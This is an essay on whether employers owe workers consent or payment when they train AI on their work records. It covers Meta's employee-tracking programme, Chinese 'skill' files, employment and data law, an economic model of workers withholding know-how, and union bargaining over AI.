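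Reviewers asked for more at 583 of the 680 points. A program that always asked would therefore agree with them 86% of the time without any judgement at all. To correct for this, Zhong and colleagues work out the agreement separately for the two kinds of point and average them, so that always asking scores 50%. They also give a score for requests, which is the share of "ask" points where the model asked, multiplied by the average mark for what it asked for. They tested 33 models or versions of models, including these:

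| | Asked when the reviewer asked | Proceeded when the reviewer did | Average of the two | Request score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always ask | 100% | 0% | 50% | – |
| Kimi-K3 | 89.0% | 29.9% | 59.5% | 77.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 88.5% | 23.7% | 56.1% | 76.0% |
| Ling-2.6-1T | 96.6% | 7.2% | 51.9% | 79.8% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 57.8% | 29.9% | 43.9% | 50.7% |

Kimi-K3 had the best average of all 33 models, and Ling-2.6-1T had the best request score. Qwen3.7-Max made the best-aimed requests, with an average mark of 87.7%, but it asked so rarely that its total was low. The strongest models usually asked for the right evidence but were poor at detecting when the reviewers thought they had enough. Even Kimi-K3 asked for more evidence at seven in ten of the points where the reviewer was satisfied. In Marta's bank, that would mean writing to the café owner again after the invoice had arrived.

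The models answered once, without examples or lengthy reasoning first, so they might do better in normal use. The reviewer continued at only 97 points, all from one company's procedures, and another competent reviewer might have asked for more at some of them. Zhong and colleagues do not claim that the recorded choice was the only right one.

### How much of the skill comes from staff records

The models in this test were not trained on the 104 reviews, so the results indicate what a general model can do before it sees a company's files. It can already do a good deal, but it can't judge when that company would consider a case settled. A model is unlikely to learn this from public textbooks and regulations, but it would from the reviewers' records, so this is probably where those records are most valuable.

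None of the figures from Revolut, HSBC or Nasdaq Verafin separates the contribution of staff records from that of a better general model. To separate them, a company would need to test both its older and newer models with and without the records. Suppose the older model scores 70 without the records and 80 with them, while the newer one scores 85 without and 88 with, a total improvement of 18 points. The records seem to have contributed ten points if the company added them before changing the model, and three if it changed the model first. Both accounts are correct, so the size of the analysts' contribution depends partly on whether the company measures it before or after changing the model.

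The small gain that *ComplianceNLP* reported from 50 local examples provides half of such a comparison. FinRiskAtlas has some indirect evidence on the other half, from a separate test of financial knowledge. FinR1-7B, a small model specialised in finance, scored 68.9, and Qwen2.5-7B, a general model of the same size, scored 63.4. The much larger general model Qwen3.7-Max scored 80.4, a gain over Qwen2.5-7B about three times as large as FinR1-7B's. FinR1-7B learned from financial material in general, not one firm's decisions, so these scores may not apply to Marta's files.

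Revolut's experience suggests that records can also save a firm money. According to Lichtenberg, Irvine said that the company first used closed models from leading AI developers to find out what worked, then moved the work to open models it had trained on its own data, at a third of the cost. Even if the records added little accuracy, they may have been valuable because they let a cheaper model do the job.

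### Decisions that people still approve

Duransoy said that Revolut's human reviewers now look into "much more complex cases". Each company still largely decides how much a system may do alone. US banking regulators issued new guidance on model risk in April 2026, but it excludes generative AI and AI agents, according to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026). Hsu is a former acting head of the agency that supervises America's national banks.

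Their draft proposes a scale of autonomy, which shows where companies might involve a person. An agent that prepares loan applications gathers the documents by itself but waits for approval before each change to the bank's systems. An agent that watches for suspicious share trading closes low-scoring alerts itself, giving written reasons, and passes on any that involve a restricted share or an unfamiliar pattern. Software that blocks fraudulent card payments has only milliseconds to act, so it needs no approval at the time, but it must stay within rules set in advance. Banks also face a time limit on instant euro transfers, which PYMNTS says they must check within ten seconds.

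Human approval is most useful where a mistake would do serious harm, where there is time to prevent it, and where the case is unlike those the system learned from. It does little good if the person agrees automatically. Hsu and colleagues would reject a company's claim of human control if its logs showed "reflexive acceptance". An analyst who receives one sensible draft after another, nearly all of them about false alarms, could easily start approving them without checking.

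The system may also close alerts wrongly, and approving escalations does not catch those mistakes. An investigator will soon notice if it wrongly escalates the café's payment, but nobody looks again at a launderer's alert that it closes. A bank can guard against this by having experienced analysts reinvestigate a random sample of closed alerts, which would also give it better training data than its old verdicts. The sample has to be large because, if one closure in 400 is wrong, 1,000 reinvestigated alerts will contain only two or three mistakes. The bank will find them only if it still employs people who can recognise them.

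## Do workers consent to the recording?

Premise 4 of the critics' argument is that Marta could not freely refuse to let the bank train a model on her cases. If she freely agreed, critics can complain about the price she got, but they can hardly say the bank took anything.

Marta's agreement would count only if she knew what the bank intends, could say no without losing her job or suffering in some other way, and agreed to this particular use of the records. A patient who lets a hospital keep her X-rays hasn't agreed to appear in its advertisements. Similarly, Marta has always known that the bank logs her verdicts, because auditors read them, but that doesn't mean she has agreed to let a model learn from them.

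The survey by Cullen and colleagues suggests that many workers lack the knowledge they would need to consent. Even someone who answered all its questions about AI correctly might not know whether her own employer trains AI on her files.

### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

Meta told its employees about the recording. Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026) reports that one of the company's research scientists posted a memo on 21 April 2026 about new software called the Model Capability Initiative. The software would run on the work computers of staff in the United States, record their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related apps and websites, and take occasional snapshots of their screens. Meta wanted to improve its models at things they did badly, such as using dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. According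 to the memo, staff could "help our models get better simply by doing their daily work".

A spokesman, Andy Stone, promised that Meta would not use the data to assess anyone's performance. He said there were safeguards for sensitive content but did not say which content they covered.

Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* quotes two answers that Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, gave to staff. When an employee asked about opting out, he replied, "No there is no opt out on your work provided laptop". He suggested that staff who worried that the software would see their private Gmail might prefer not to check it at work.

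That same week, Meta confirmed it would lay off 10% of its workforce, about 8,000 people, and leave 6,000 vacancies unfilled. The recording had only just begun, so it can't have made those jobs unnecessary. But Bosworth had also written that he wanted AI agents to "primarily do the work" while employees directed and reviewed them, and that he wanted the agents to learn from the moments when a person had to step in. An employee who objected to the software would have done so while the company was choosing whom to lay off.

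Meta left its European staff out of the recording. Platformer attributed this to European privacy law and worker protections, and joked that employees could opt out only by moving to Europe.

On 12 May, flyers calling the programme an "Employee Data Extraction Factory" appeared in several of Meta's US offices (The Next Web, *Meta employees protest new mouse-tracking software days before mass layoffs*, 2026). A petition to scrap it drew more than 1,800 signatures (Business Standard, *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired*, 2026). Employees feared that the software would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and some feared it would help to replace them. Others complained that it also logged code changes, links they copied and the times their computers went to sleep (HR Grapevine, 2026). If they were right, the April announcement did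 not disclose everything the software recorded.

The software asked for consent, though Meta had said nobody could opt out. Some employees repeatedly ignored the request and others disabled the program in their computer's settings, according to heise's *After protests*. In June the company let staff pause the recording for 30 minutes at a time. It also said it would store summaries of what they did instead of the exact words they typed. People could apply for an exemption if they handled sensitive material or were short of bandwidth or battery power, but these grounds did not cover somebody who simply did not want to train the model.

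Then, on 22 June, an engineer at Meta warned colleagues that anyone in the company could open the databases of recorded activity. WIRED's *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program Following Internal Data Leak* reported that Meta paused the programme the same day and said it had no sign that any employee had misused the access. The exposed material reportedly included private conversations and performance data. Bosworth, who had promised tight control of the data, admitted that the company had not met the standards of its own privacy review, according to the news site Futurism. So even employees who were happy with the April terms had not agreed to this exposure of their data.

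The programme was still suspended in September. Meta said it had not been cancelled and indicated that taking part would be optional if it came back. That would answer the main objection, as long as managers could not see who had declined. Business Standard noted that Meta had not explained how it had used the data.

A lawsuit casts doubt on Meta's promise about performance. Twenty-six current and former employees allege that Meta scored people for the May layoffs using data that included their keystrokes and activity, and that the scoring penalised those who had taken medical or family leave. They also allege that Meta announced the monitoring only after it had begun. Meta replied that people made the decisions and that the claims "lack merit", according to HRD's *Meta sued for AI-driven layoffs targeting employees on protected leave*. If the plaintiffs are right, Meta broke the promise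 it made when it asked staff to accept the recording.

Meta told its staff that it was collecting data for training, but for two months it gave them hardly any way to refuse. Marta's bank, by contrast, may have told her nothing, and she wrote her notes for another purpose. Under Wertheimer's theory of exploitation, her ignorance could be enough to make the bargain unfair even if she could easily find another job.

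### "Skills" in China

Some employers in China ask staff to write down their know-how themselves as a "skill", a file of instructions and background information that an AI agent reads before it does a task. Like a bank's store of precedents, a skill does not change the model.

The idea became famous through colleague.skill, a free program released on 30 March 2026. Zhou Tianyi, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, built it in about four hours to preserve the knowledge that is lost when someone leaves. A user uploads a colleague's chat logs, weekly reports and documents, and the program produces an agent that imitates how the colleague worked and wrote. More than 6,600 people bookmarked the project within five days, according to The World of Chinese's *Humans Distilled* (2026).

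Work in China describes a gaming media company in Shandong that made a digital double of an employee who had resigned, with his consent. The double can answer routine questions, tidy spreadsheets and send calendar invitations, though a source at the company conceded that it is not as smart as he was. But the method doesn't require consent, since anyone who has the messages can upload them. Users soon made copies of their bosses, academic supervisors and former partners. A chat log also contains other people's messages, so one employee's permission can't cover everyone in it.

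An employee who writes a skill on request knows what it is for but may have no way to refuse. Deng Xiaoxian, an AI product manager with a law degree, released an "anti-distillation" tool within days of colleague.skill going viral. It rewrites a skill to leave out the useful part while still looking professional. China Daily tested it on advice to open a feature article by putting a character in a specific scene, where dialogue or a critical decision would bring out the theme. The tool changed this to a statement that an opening can take different forms, depending on the effect the writer wants.

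Deng's tool, which helps workers pretend to agree, is some evidence of pressure, because someone who felt free to refuse would not need it. It is unclear how many people have used it on a real employer. A joke that The World of Chinese recorded among office workers is also some evidence of pressure: "My skill has been uploaded, and my desk has been cleared."

A worker who writes a skill herself has more control than Meta's staff had with its software, because she chooses the words. The honest way to use that control would be to agree the terms beforehand. Chen Tianhao of Tsinghua University argues that know-how workers develop on the job should in principle belong to them, and that contracts should define who may use it and how far. Such contracts would deal with the vagueness, but workers would still be under pressure if the employer drafted the clause and every applicant had to sign it.

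### Refusing in the United States and Canada

Most American employment is "at will", so an employer can dismiss someone for almost any reason or none. Ajunwa told Reuters that no federal law limits the surveillance of workers, and that state laws require at most that employers tell staff about it in broad terms. Connecticut and Delaware, for example, require written notice of electronic monitoring, according to TechTarget's *Meta's AI training with keystrokes*. If the bank notified Marta that it monitors her screen, she wouldn't necessarily learn that it also trains a model on the recordings.

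De Stefano warns that an American who refuses alone can be accused of insubordination unless some existing legal protection applies. The flyers at Meta cited one, the National Labor Relations Act, which protects employees who act together over their working conditions, even without a union. Signing a petition with 1,800 colleagues is therefore safer than switching off the software alone. However, Meta's contracts send disputes to individual arbitration, and the 26 plaintiffs are not seeking relief for the whole workforce. Mary Fosse's bill in Washington state would be stronger than a notice requirement because it would limit what employers may do with workplace data.

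In Canada, if an employer imposes a substantial change to the job without agreement, the employee can claim constructive dismissal, meaning that the change amounts to a dismissal. The employee may then be entitled to notice or pay in its place, and sometimes to severance or damages. De Stefano thinks compulsory AI training could count as such a change, but he also sees why a court might disagree. If Marta worked in Toronto, her bank could point out that her title, salary, hours and tasks were the same as before. Even if she won, she would normally have had to give up the job to make the claim, so she could get money but not the right to stay and refuse.

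### Europe's doubts about an employee's "yes"

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs any use of information about an identifiable person, including an employee. Under the GDPR, consent is valid only if the person gives it freely and can withdraw it. The preamble warns against relying on consent where one side has clearly more power than the other, and regulators seldom regard an employee's consent as free. A European bank with 200 signed consent forms would still need another legal ground, such as a legal duty or a "legitimate interest" that is not outweighed by the effect on its staff.

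Marta's bank has a legal duty to keep a record of her verdicts, but that duty does not extend to training a model. The GDPR also restricts reusing data for a purpose incompatible with the original one. Relevant factors include how closely the purposes are connected, the setting in which the employer collected the data, and the consequences for the person. The bank has a decent argument, because it recorded the alerts to catch money launderers and the model would serve the same purpose. Marta could reply that the consequences for her are different, because the model could reduce the bank's need for analysts, which audits never did. The bank's argument would be much weaker if it sold the files to a company building a general office assistant.

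De Stefano argues that employers should not reuse data from monitoring, quality control or ordinary administration to train AI unless there are strong safeguards and workers have power over the decision.

A ban on reuse would do little about a log like Meta's, because the company collected the data for training from the start. In Europe, the dispute would be about whether so much recording was necessary. De Stefano told Reuters that the recording would probably violate the GDPR. He said Italy expressly forbids electronic monitoring of productivity, and German courts accept keystroke logging only in exceptional circumstances, such as suspicion of a serious crime.

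These rules protect information about Marta, and they protect her know-how only incidentally. If the bank anonymized the files so thoroughly that nobody could identify the analysts, the GDPR would no longer protect them, but a model could learn much the same from the files. The bank might also rely on its legitimate interest and train without asking anyone. Marta could object, but the bank could override her objection if it showed compelling reasons. She has more protection than an American analyst, but the training could well be lawful in Europe without her consent.

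In Germany, an employer needs the agreement of the works council, which the staff elect, before introducing technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board decides. This rule clearly covers keystroke logging, but a bank that trains a model on old files from software the council approved years ago could argue that it is introducing no new monitoring.

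The law professor Veena Dubal thinks that even European data rights work badly for employees, according to a review of her *Data Laws at Work* in the online law journal Jotwell. Workers struggle to understand what employers tell them about the systems that assess them, and because those systems assess workers in relation to one another, one person can't effectively challenge the result. Dubal wants independent audits and bans on some uses. The EU's AI Act does require employers to tell workers about certain AI systems, but knowing that a model is in use doesn't tell workers whose decisions it was trained on.

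### One refusal among two hundred

Another problem would remain however much individual consent improved. Suppose the bank tells all 200 analysts exactly what it plans and lets anyone refuse without penalty. Under the earlier wage formula, Marta's daily pay is half of (€400 − A), where A is what the AI produces without her. If everyone's files go into the model, A is €100 and her pay falls from €200 to €150.

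If each analyst's files contribute equally, each set adds €0.50 to A and lowers every analyst's pay by €0.25 a day. If the bank offers €1 a day for permission, Marta gains €0.75 by accepting, whatever her colleagues do. The same is true for each of them, so all 200 accept, and everyone ends up with €151 a day. If they had all refused, they would have kept €200 a day.

Each analyst knew the plan, could refuse, and agreed to this use, so premise 4 is false in this example. Each is still €49 a day worse off. Marta could withhold only her own files, and nearly all of her loss came from other people's files, so refusing would have done little to prevent it. Real files overlap, so one analyst's refusal would probably matter even less in practice.

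The example leaves out any benefit the AI might bring to the analysts' own work, which could raise their pay again. Where the loss is real, though, the example supports De Stefano's view that a right of individual refusal is useful but no substitute for a joint decision. It also weakens any defence of the practice that relies on signed consent forms, because a form can make the use of Marta's own files acceptable to her even if the analysts would not have chosen the overall result.

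### Does staying in the job count as agreement?

Defenders can reply that jobs have never required separate consent to each new practice. Marta did not sign anything when the bank changed its case software, began checking a sample of her decisions, or rewrote the training manual using what analysts had learned. When she took the job, she accepted that her employer would decide how to organise the work. Meta told its staff what it was doing, and anyone who disliked it could leave.

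They can also give a practical reason not to ask for volunteers. Taivo Pungas, chief technology officer of the software company Pactum, told TechTarget that an opt-in programme would be ideal but that the people who join may be unrepresentative. At Marta's bank, the analysts with the most distinctive skills have the most to lose from sharing them, and if they stayed out, the model would learn only from the other analysts.

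Much of this is right. Nobody thinks the bank needs Marta's permission to buy fraud software, even if the software makes her job less valuable, so critics have to explain why using her own files is different. De Stefano's explanation is that supplying training material is a separate function she never agreed to. This depends on what she could reasonably have understood the job to include. An analyst who joins in December 2026, after reading a contract that plainly mentions AI training, has agreed to it much as she has agreed to the hours.

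The right to leave is weaker evidence of agreement for people already in the job. Suppose Marta would want €2,000 to accept AI training on her records, and moving to another bank would cost her €6,000 in lost pay and time. She would stay, but that would show only that she minds the training less than losing €6,000. If moving cost only €500, she would leave unless the bank paid her to accept the training.

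Changing jobs has become harder for tech workers. Bansal (2026) reported in *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* that tech companies had laid off more than 150,000 workers in 2026 by mid-June. A Google engineer with 14 years at the company told Bansal that people like him used to have several other jobs to go to, and no longer do. A Meta employee in London said colleagues used to see their bargain as "high pay, chance of layoff, fair deal". That view, which is close to the defenders' own, kept those colleagues from organising for years. The employee thought that monitoring and having to train AI models were not part of the deal, and chose to recruit for a union instead of resigning.

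## What workers might be owed, and who would bargain for it

Some people see nothing wrong with copying Marta's skill as long as she shares in the gain. They would let the bank train on her files and keep the model. Their only complaint is the first half of premise 5 in the critics' argument, that the bank pays her nothing for the transfer. An employer can answer this more easily than the critics' other complaints, because it only has to pay.

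The amount owed is harder to determine. If the bank owes Marta for what she loses, the sum is €50 a day in the earlier wage example. If it owes her a share of what it gains, the sum depends on how much the staff's records improve the model. Or it could pay what it would cost to hire someone to produce the same material, as AI companies already do. These sums may be very different.

### What people do once they know

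The best evidence that workers want payment comes from an experiment by Cullen and colleagues. In its March 2026 version, 41% of informed participants refused $10 for their survey data, compared with 25% of the others. Informed participants were also less willing to take part in future surveys at their existing pay, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute.

The researchers used survey data because they recruited everyone through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and some companies now build AI models that answer surveys in people's place. A participant who sold her answers might therefore have been training her own competitor, as Marta might be. Refusing also cost her $10, unlike simply stating an opinion.

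A preliminary draft from September 2025 had found a much weaker effect. The researchers asked participants for permission to use that day's answers to develop AI. The great majority agreed, and knowing about the training lowered the share by only about 3%, a result on the edge of statistical significance. The researchers also asked what participants would charge to take a 100-minute follow-up survey, which would be used to build an AI model of their views. Participants who knew about the training wanted $13 more than the others, but the difference could have been chance. The gap shrank to $4 when the question warned that the researchers might use other people's data if the price was too high.

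The effect was 3% in one version and a gap of 16 percentage points in the next, which suggests that the result depends a lot on how the researchers put the question. The experiment is good evidence that people hold back more once they know, but it is a poor guide to how much more. Their reasons are also unclear, because the 2025 video described workplace surveillance as well as AI, and some people may have just disliked the idea of an employer watching them.

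The percentages probably don't carry over to an office. A survey taker who refuses loses $10 and has no boss to answer to. Marta could lose her job by refusing, but she also has more reason to refuse because she has years of salary to protect. When the 2025 survey asked about people's main jobs, informed participants were more likely to say they would refuse extra monitoring or avoid documenting their work, and an index of such answers rose by 35%, though these were only stated intentions.

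### How holding back can leave everyone worse off

Cullen and colleagues also built a mathematical model of withholding, which is a worker's deliberate choice to record, document or show less of how the job is done. It has two periods, for example this year and next year, and runs as follows:

1. This year, the bank agrees a wage with each analyst. The wage cannot depend on how much know-how she shows, because the bank doesn't know what she knows until she shows it.
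2. Each analyst decides how much to show. Hiding some of it takes effort, which is a cost to her.
3. The bank trains an AI on whatever the analysts showed.
4. Next year they bargain again. The bank's outside option now includes the AI.

Next year's wage is γ × (θ − α), where θ is what the analyst produces, α is what the AI would produce without her, and γ is the share of the difference that she can bargain for. Marta's pay fell from €200 to €150 under the same formula, with γ at one half and θ at €400 a day. In this case, though, α depends on what the analysts chose to show.

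Suppose Marta and Jonas are the bank's only analysts. Each produces €400 of work a day when using everything they know, and €360 when holding some back. One analyst's full records add €50 a day to what the AI can do alone, while the thin records of an analyst who holds back add €10. Holding back takes each of them effort equivalent to €5 a day.

If Jonas shares everything, Marta's wage next year is ½ × (400 − 100) = €150 if she does the same, and ½ × (400 − 60) = €170 if she holds back. If Jonas holds back, the figures are €170 and €190. Either way, holding back costs her €5 a day this year and gains her €20 a day next year, so she holds back, and Jonas does too.

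| | Analyst's pay, this year and next | Bank's profit per analyst, this year and next | Total for both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | €200 + €200 | €200 + €200 | €800 |
| Training, analysts unaware | €200 + €150 | €200 + €250 | €800 |
| Training, analysts aware | €190 + €190 | €170 + €210 | €755 after the €5 of effort |

(The €190 this year comes from the same even split, applied to everything both sides expect to gain by agreeing, including the effects on next year's wages.)

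The bank does best if its analysts never find out, which gives it a reason to keep quiet. If they know, it gets €380, less than the €400 it would get by promising never to train on their records. The training creates no extra output in any of these cases. In the model, a desk produces either the analyst's work or the AI's, whichever is worth more, so an AI that is worse than the analyst is useful only as a threat. The bank's extra €50 in the second row comes from the analyst's pay, and there is no gain to share.

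In the most extreme case that Cullen and colleagues prove, hiding know-how has no direct downside for analysts, and they can hide all of it. Every analyst then hides everything this year, no work gets done, and the bank and all its analysts are worse off. No bank works like that, because analysts like Marta have to give a verdict on every alert.

The model also uses one number for both the know-how an analyst shows and the work she gets done. But if Marta wrote a shorter note, she would deprive the bank of a good training example while hardly reducing the work she got done that day. For jobs like hers, the predicted fall in output is probably too large.

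Some workers may not be able to hold back. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (2026) points out that where the work runs through an AI assistant, withholding may mean giving up the assistant. If losing it cost Marta more than €20 a day, she would share everything and accept the lower wage next year. She would also have little reason to hold back in a large office, because colleagues who shared would have taught the AI most of what it needed.

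### Selling records one by one or together

An obvious remedy is to let workers own and sell their records. Of three policies in the 2025 survey, this had the most support among informed participants, at about 70% according to the draft's text and 64% according to its chart. Support was 46% both for letting colleagues decide and sell jointly and for banning AI training on ordinary work data.

Individual ownership removes workers' reason to hold back, because good records now earn them money. But the records may earn them very little. Suppose the AI is worth €100 to the bank if it has either Marta's records or Jonas's, and no more if it has both. Suppose also that any deal splits the gain evenly between the bank and the seller. When Marta negotiates, she has to expect Jonas to sell. The bank will then have its €100 AI whatever she does, so her records add nothing and her price is zero. The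 same is true for Jonas. If they sell as a pair, the bank gets no AI without a deal, so the gain is the full €100 and they get €50, or €25 each.

The result depends on how much the two sets of records overlap:

| AI's value with one analyst's records | With both | Each sells alone | They sell together |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100 | €100 | €0 each | €25 each |
| €100 | €140 | €20 each | €35 each |
| €100 | €200 | €50 each | €50 each |

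In the last row, the AI learns nothing from Jonas's cases that it also learns from Marta's, so the two gain nothing by selling together. Analysts at the same bank are probably nearer the first row, because they took the same training course and see the same kinds of alert.

Owning her records might not even protect Marta's wage. Cullen and colleagues prove that if there are at least three equally skilled workers, and any one person's records are as useful as everyone's combined, each worker ends up worse off than if the AI did not exist. The bank can still have the AI without Marta's records, so her wage next year is again half of €300. Stronger bargaining power would not prevent the loss. If she could claim the whole difference instead of half, she would get €300, down from the €400 she could once have claimed. One of the nine policies Acemoglu and colleagues propose is intellectual property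 protection for workers' expertise, which could have the same problem if each worker held the right alone.

Under collective ownership, the bank loses all the records as well as the staff if talks break down. It can no longer use the AI to replace the analysts, so their wage returns to €200 and they have no reason to hide anything. If the AI outperformed them and could do €450 of work a day, each desk would produce €450 and each analyst's wage would rise to €225. If the bank owned the records, the same AI would reduce their wage to zero in this model.

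Bargaining together would also make the records easier to price. One analyst's files barely affect a model, but a bank could measure what all 200 analysts' files are worth by comparing models trained with and without them.

### Where the model could fail

Cullen and colleagues assume that an AI trained on no staff records is worth nothing, but general models can already do part of a compliance reviewer's job. Suppose a model could do €60 worth of Marta's daily work before training on the bank's files and €100 worth after. If the analysts jointly withdrew their records, the bank would still have the €60 version, and their daily wage would be ½ × (400 − 60) = €170. They would recover €20 of the €50 a day that the AI cost them. If a later general model could do €95 worth of the work without the bank's files, they would recover only €2.50.

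The bank could also buy a system trained on another bank's analysts, and then Marta's colleagues would have nothing to withdraw. Collective ownership at one employer therefore works best when the know-how is specific to that employer.

The model also leaves out two things that would help the workers. First, its AI can replace an analyst's work but never help her with it, whereas the customer-support workers whom Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied got faster with their AI assistant. Second, its records never go out of date. *No Last Mile* (2026), a theoretical paper on the market for human data, predicts that firms will keep using labour to produce such data, and will use more where conditions change quickly. If new laundering methods made the bank's AI lose 30% of its value each year without fresh records, the €100 would fall to €70 after one year and €49 after two. Analysts who had sold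 their old files for nothing could then bargain over the new ones.

A union also has to divide the money, and Cullen and colleagues admit that its most and least skilled members could come into conflict over how to do it. Suppose 200 analysts' records are worth €100 together and €60 without Marta's. If the union gets half the value and splits it equally, each analyst receives 25 cents. If Marta sold her records alone while the others sold theirs, she would add €40 and, with the same half share, get €20. The best analysts, whose files the bank most wants, have the most reason to leave the group.

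Finally, workers would need a legal claim to records they made on the employer's computers, using its customers' data. Cullen and colleagues concede that such a claim may be hard to establish.

### Is data a kind of labour?

The argument over paying for data began with the users of websites. In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?*, Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues (2018) observed that companies usually treat users' data as capital, created by watching people who consent. They argued that the data is at least partly the users' labour. They thought payment could encourage people to contribute, spread the gains more evenly and calm fears of automation. They expected resistance from the dominant companies, which they called "data monopsonists", meaning buyers with so little competition that they can dictate the price. They thought competition, regulation or a "data labor movement" could counter these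 companies' power.

Marta differs from a website's users because her employer already pays her for her labour. If labour means effort, the bank owes her nothing more for training a model on an alert she had to close anyway, because the training takes no extra effort from her. Her best claim is to something like a royalty rather than overtime, since some people are paid for new uses of old work. A songwriter, for example, collects royalties when a radio station plays a song, without doing any more work.

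Calling data a form of labour can even help the employer, because employers normally own what they pay people to make. The bank could say it bought the records along with everything else Marta did that day. Cullen and colleagues put much the same claim to people who had not heard about AI training. Half agreed that an employer who pays for the work should have the right to its by-products, including recordings of how workers do it, and about 14% disagreed. The video raised the share who strongly disagreed only from about 6% to 11%.

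Paying workers per record would also give them a reason to agree to more recording. If the bank offered a small payment for each day of screen logs, the analysts who most needed money would accept the most surveillance, and the bank could cite the payments as proof of consent. Paying analysts a share of the model's earnings avoids this, as long as the share doesn't depend on how much of their day the bank recorded.

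### What experts earn for training AI on purpose

AI companies pay for expertise when they have to commission it. In October 2026, recruiters were offering civil rights lawyers $400 an hour to train models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each on average.

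Pay for AI training work varies widely, even within one field. *The AI Training Rate Card*, which the job board AITraining.jobs compiles from advertisements, lists median rates for finance and accounting on 4 December 2026 ranging from $18 an hour on one platform to $180 on another. Differences in where platforms hire explain some of these gaps, but not all. For jobs in law, medicine and finance that US residents could apply for, rates still ranged from $24 to $300.

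*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) uses data from micro1, a company that recruits professionals to train and test AI. Across more than 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance, the AI work paid more per hour than their main jobs. The extra pay was unequal even within a profession, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.38, where 0 means everyone gets the same and 1 means one person gets everything. The data comes from micro1, which has an interest in attracting recruits, and the hourly comparison leaves out benefits and time spent waiting for tasks.

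Unpaid waiting is a serious problem for lower-paid data workers. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15. Their median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. A quarter relied on public assistance, and only 23% had health insurance from their employer. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid for that time. Someone on the median wage who waited eight unpaid hours a week would earn about $11.75 an hour once the waiting was counted. The survey is small and comes from a union that organises these workers, but its pay figures are specific enough to take seriously.

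Marta's records might fetch between $1,800 and $18,000, though this estimate is very rough. It is what the bank would pay for 300 difficult cases if a contractor took 20 minutes to investigate and write up each one, at the platforms' finance rates of $18 to $180 an hour. If she closes 4,000 alerts a year, commissioning all of them at the same rates would cost between $24,000 and $240,000. That is a less sensible guide because her wage has already paid for the investigations, and nobody ordering data would want thousands of similar false alarms.

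Contractors can charge these prices because the data doesn't exist until they agree to make it. Under the ban that Cullen and colleagues described to their participants, firms could not train on the by-products of everyday work, so all employers would likewise have to hire people specifically to produce training data. Marta might then get a second contract, or the bank might hire cheaper people and leave her with nothing.

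Some employers already need their staff's active help to train AI. O'Connor's column in The Straits Times describes how general models disappointed the investment firm Bridgewater, whose own experts then helped to fine-tune a smaller one. The smaller model was correct about 85% of the time, compared with 50% for the general models. O'Connor thinks such projects give experienced workers more leverage than they expect, because the firm needs their cooperation. An analyst whose old files are enough to train the model has much less leverage.

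### The moderators' strike and the actors' contract

Content moderators at TikTok in Berlin asked for payment after they had trained its AI. In 2025 the company planned to close their department of about 150 people, who checked videos against its rules, and to give the work to AI and outside contractors. The moderators went on strike in July under the slogan "We trained your machines". Their union, ver.di, demanded severance of three years' pay and a twelve-month extension of their notice period. TikTok refused to negotiate with the union.

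The moderators did compliance review, and they were in the bargaining position that Cullen and colleagues' model predicts for people who negotiate late. TikTok already had their past decisions, and a strike could only withhold labour that the company was planning to do without. The union also based its demand on salaries, not on the value of the data. German employers normally have to negotiate severance with the works council in large layoffs, so severance alone would not show that a company had paid workers for training AI on their decisions.

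Actors negotiated before most of the copying had happened. Their American union, SAG-AFTRA, struck in 2023 and won rules on digital replicas, which are computer-generated copies of a performer's face, body or voice. A studio needs the actor's consent to make and use one. If it uses the replica in the production that hired the actor, it generally pays the actor for the days they would have worked in person. A similar rule at Marta's bank would pay analysts for some of the alerts that the model closes in their place.

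A star's replica is easy to trace because viewers can see whose face it is, and hard to replace because a studio that wants a particular star has no use for someone else's face. Stars are therefore in the last row of the table on overlapping records, where each seller can do well alone. Background actors are closer to the first row and need the union much more. Marta is like them, because her judgement is combined in a model with that of 199 colleagues and no customer will ask for hers specifically.

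Other unions have bargained over what AI does to the job instead of over the records. According to *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), Hollywood's writers won a rule in 2023 that bars studios from using AI-generated text to reduce a writer's credit or pay, and from making writers use AI. The NewsGuild, a journalists' union, has agreements that protect its members' work and require human oversight of AI-assisted journalism. Such terms would suit bank analysts because nobody has to work out what each file contributed. A clause that guaranteed the analysts' pay for three years after the bank introduced a model would protect Marta whether the model had learned from her, from Jonas or from the internet.

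### Bargaining beyond one employer

A union at one bank cannot stop a supplier from training on records from elsewhere. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, propose bargaining on a larger scale. Trusted organisations would represent large groups of people who produce information, such as researchers and journalists, and negotiate with the companies that run AI systems over payment, limits on how the AI is used, and what the companies must report. As a first step, Vincent and colleagues want people in these fields to form industry-wide joint ventures.

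A software supplier would then have to reach one agreement covering compliance analysts at several banks. The supplier could still train on records from countries outside the agreement or rely on a general model, so the agreement would be worth most where local rules make foreign cases a poor substitute.

The same difficulty arises in factories. In *Robotics Is Coming for Workers’ Data. It’s Time for a National Response*, McCullough, Newman and Nguyen (2026) call on the US Congress to strengthen labour law as companies collect recordings of people at work to train robots. Their article shows factory workers in Tamil Nadu, India, with cameras strapped to their heads. If one workforce refused the cameras, a robot maker could go to another, which is a reason to set minimum terms by law.

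Spanish law already gives workers' representatives a right to information about the algorithms that affect working conditions and jobs. Such rights don't compensate workers, but a union cannot negotiate a price for its members' records until it knows that the employer is using them.

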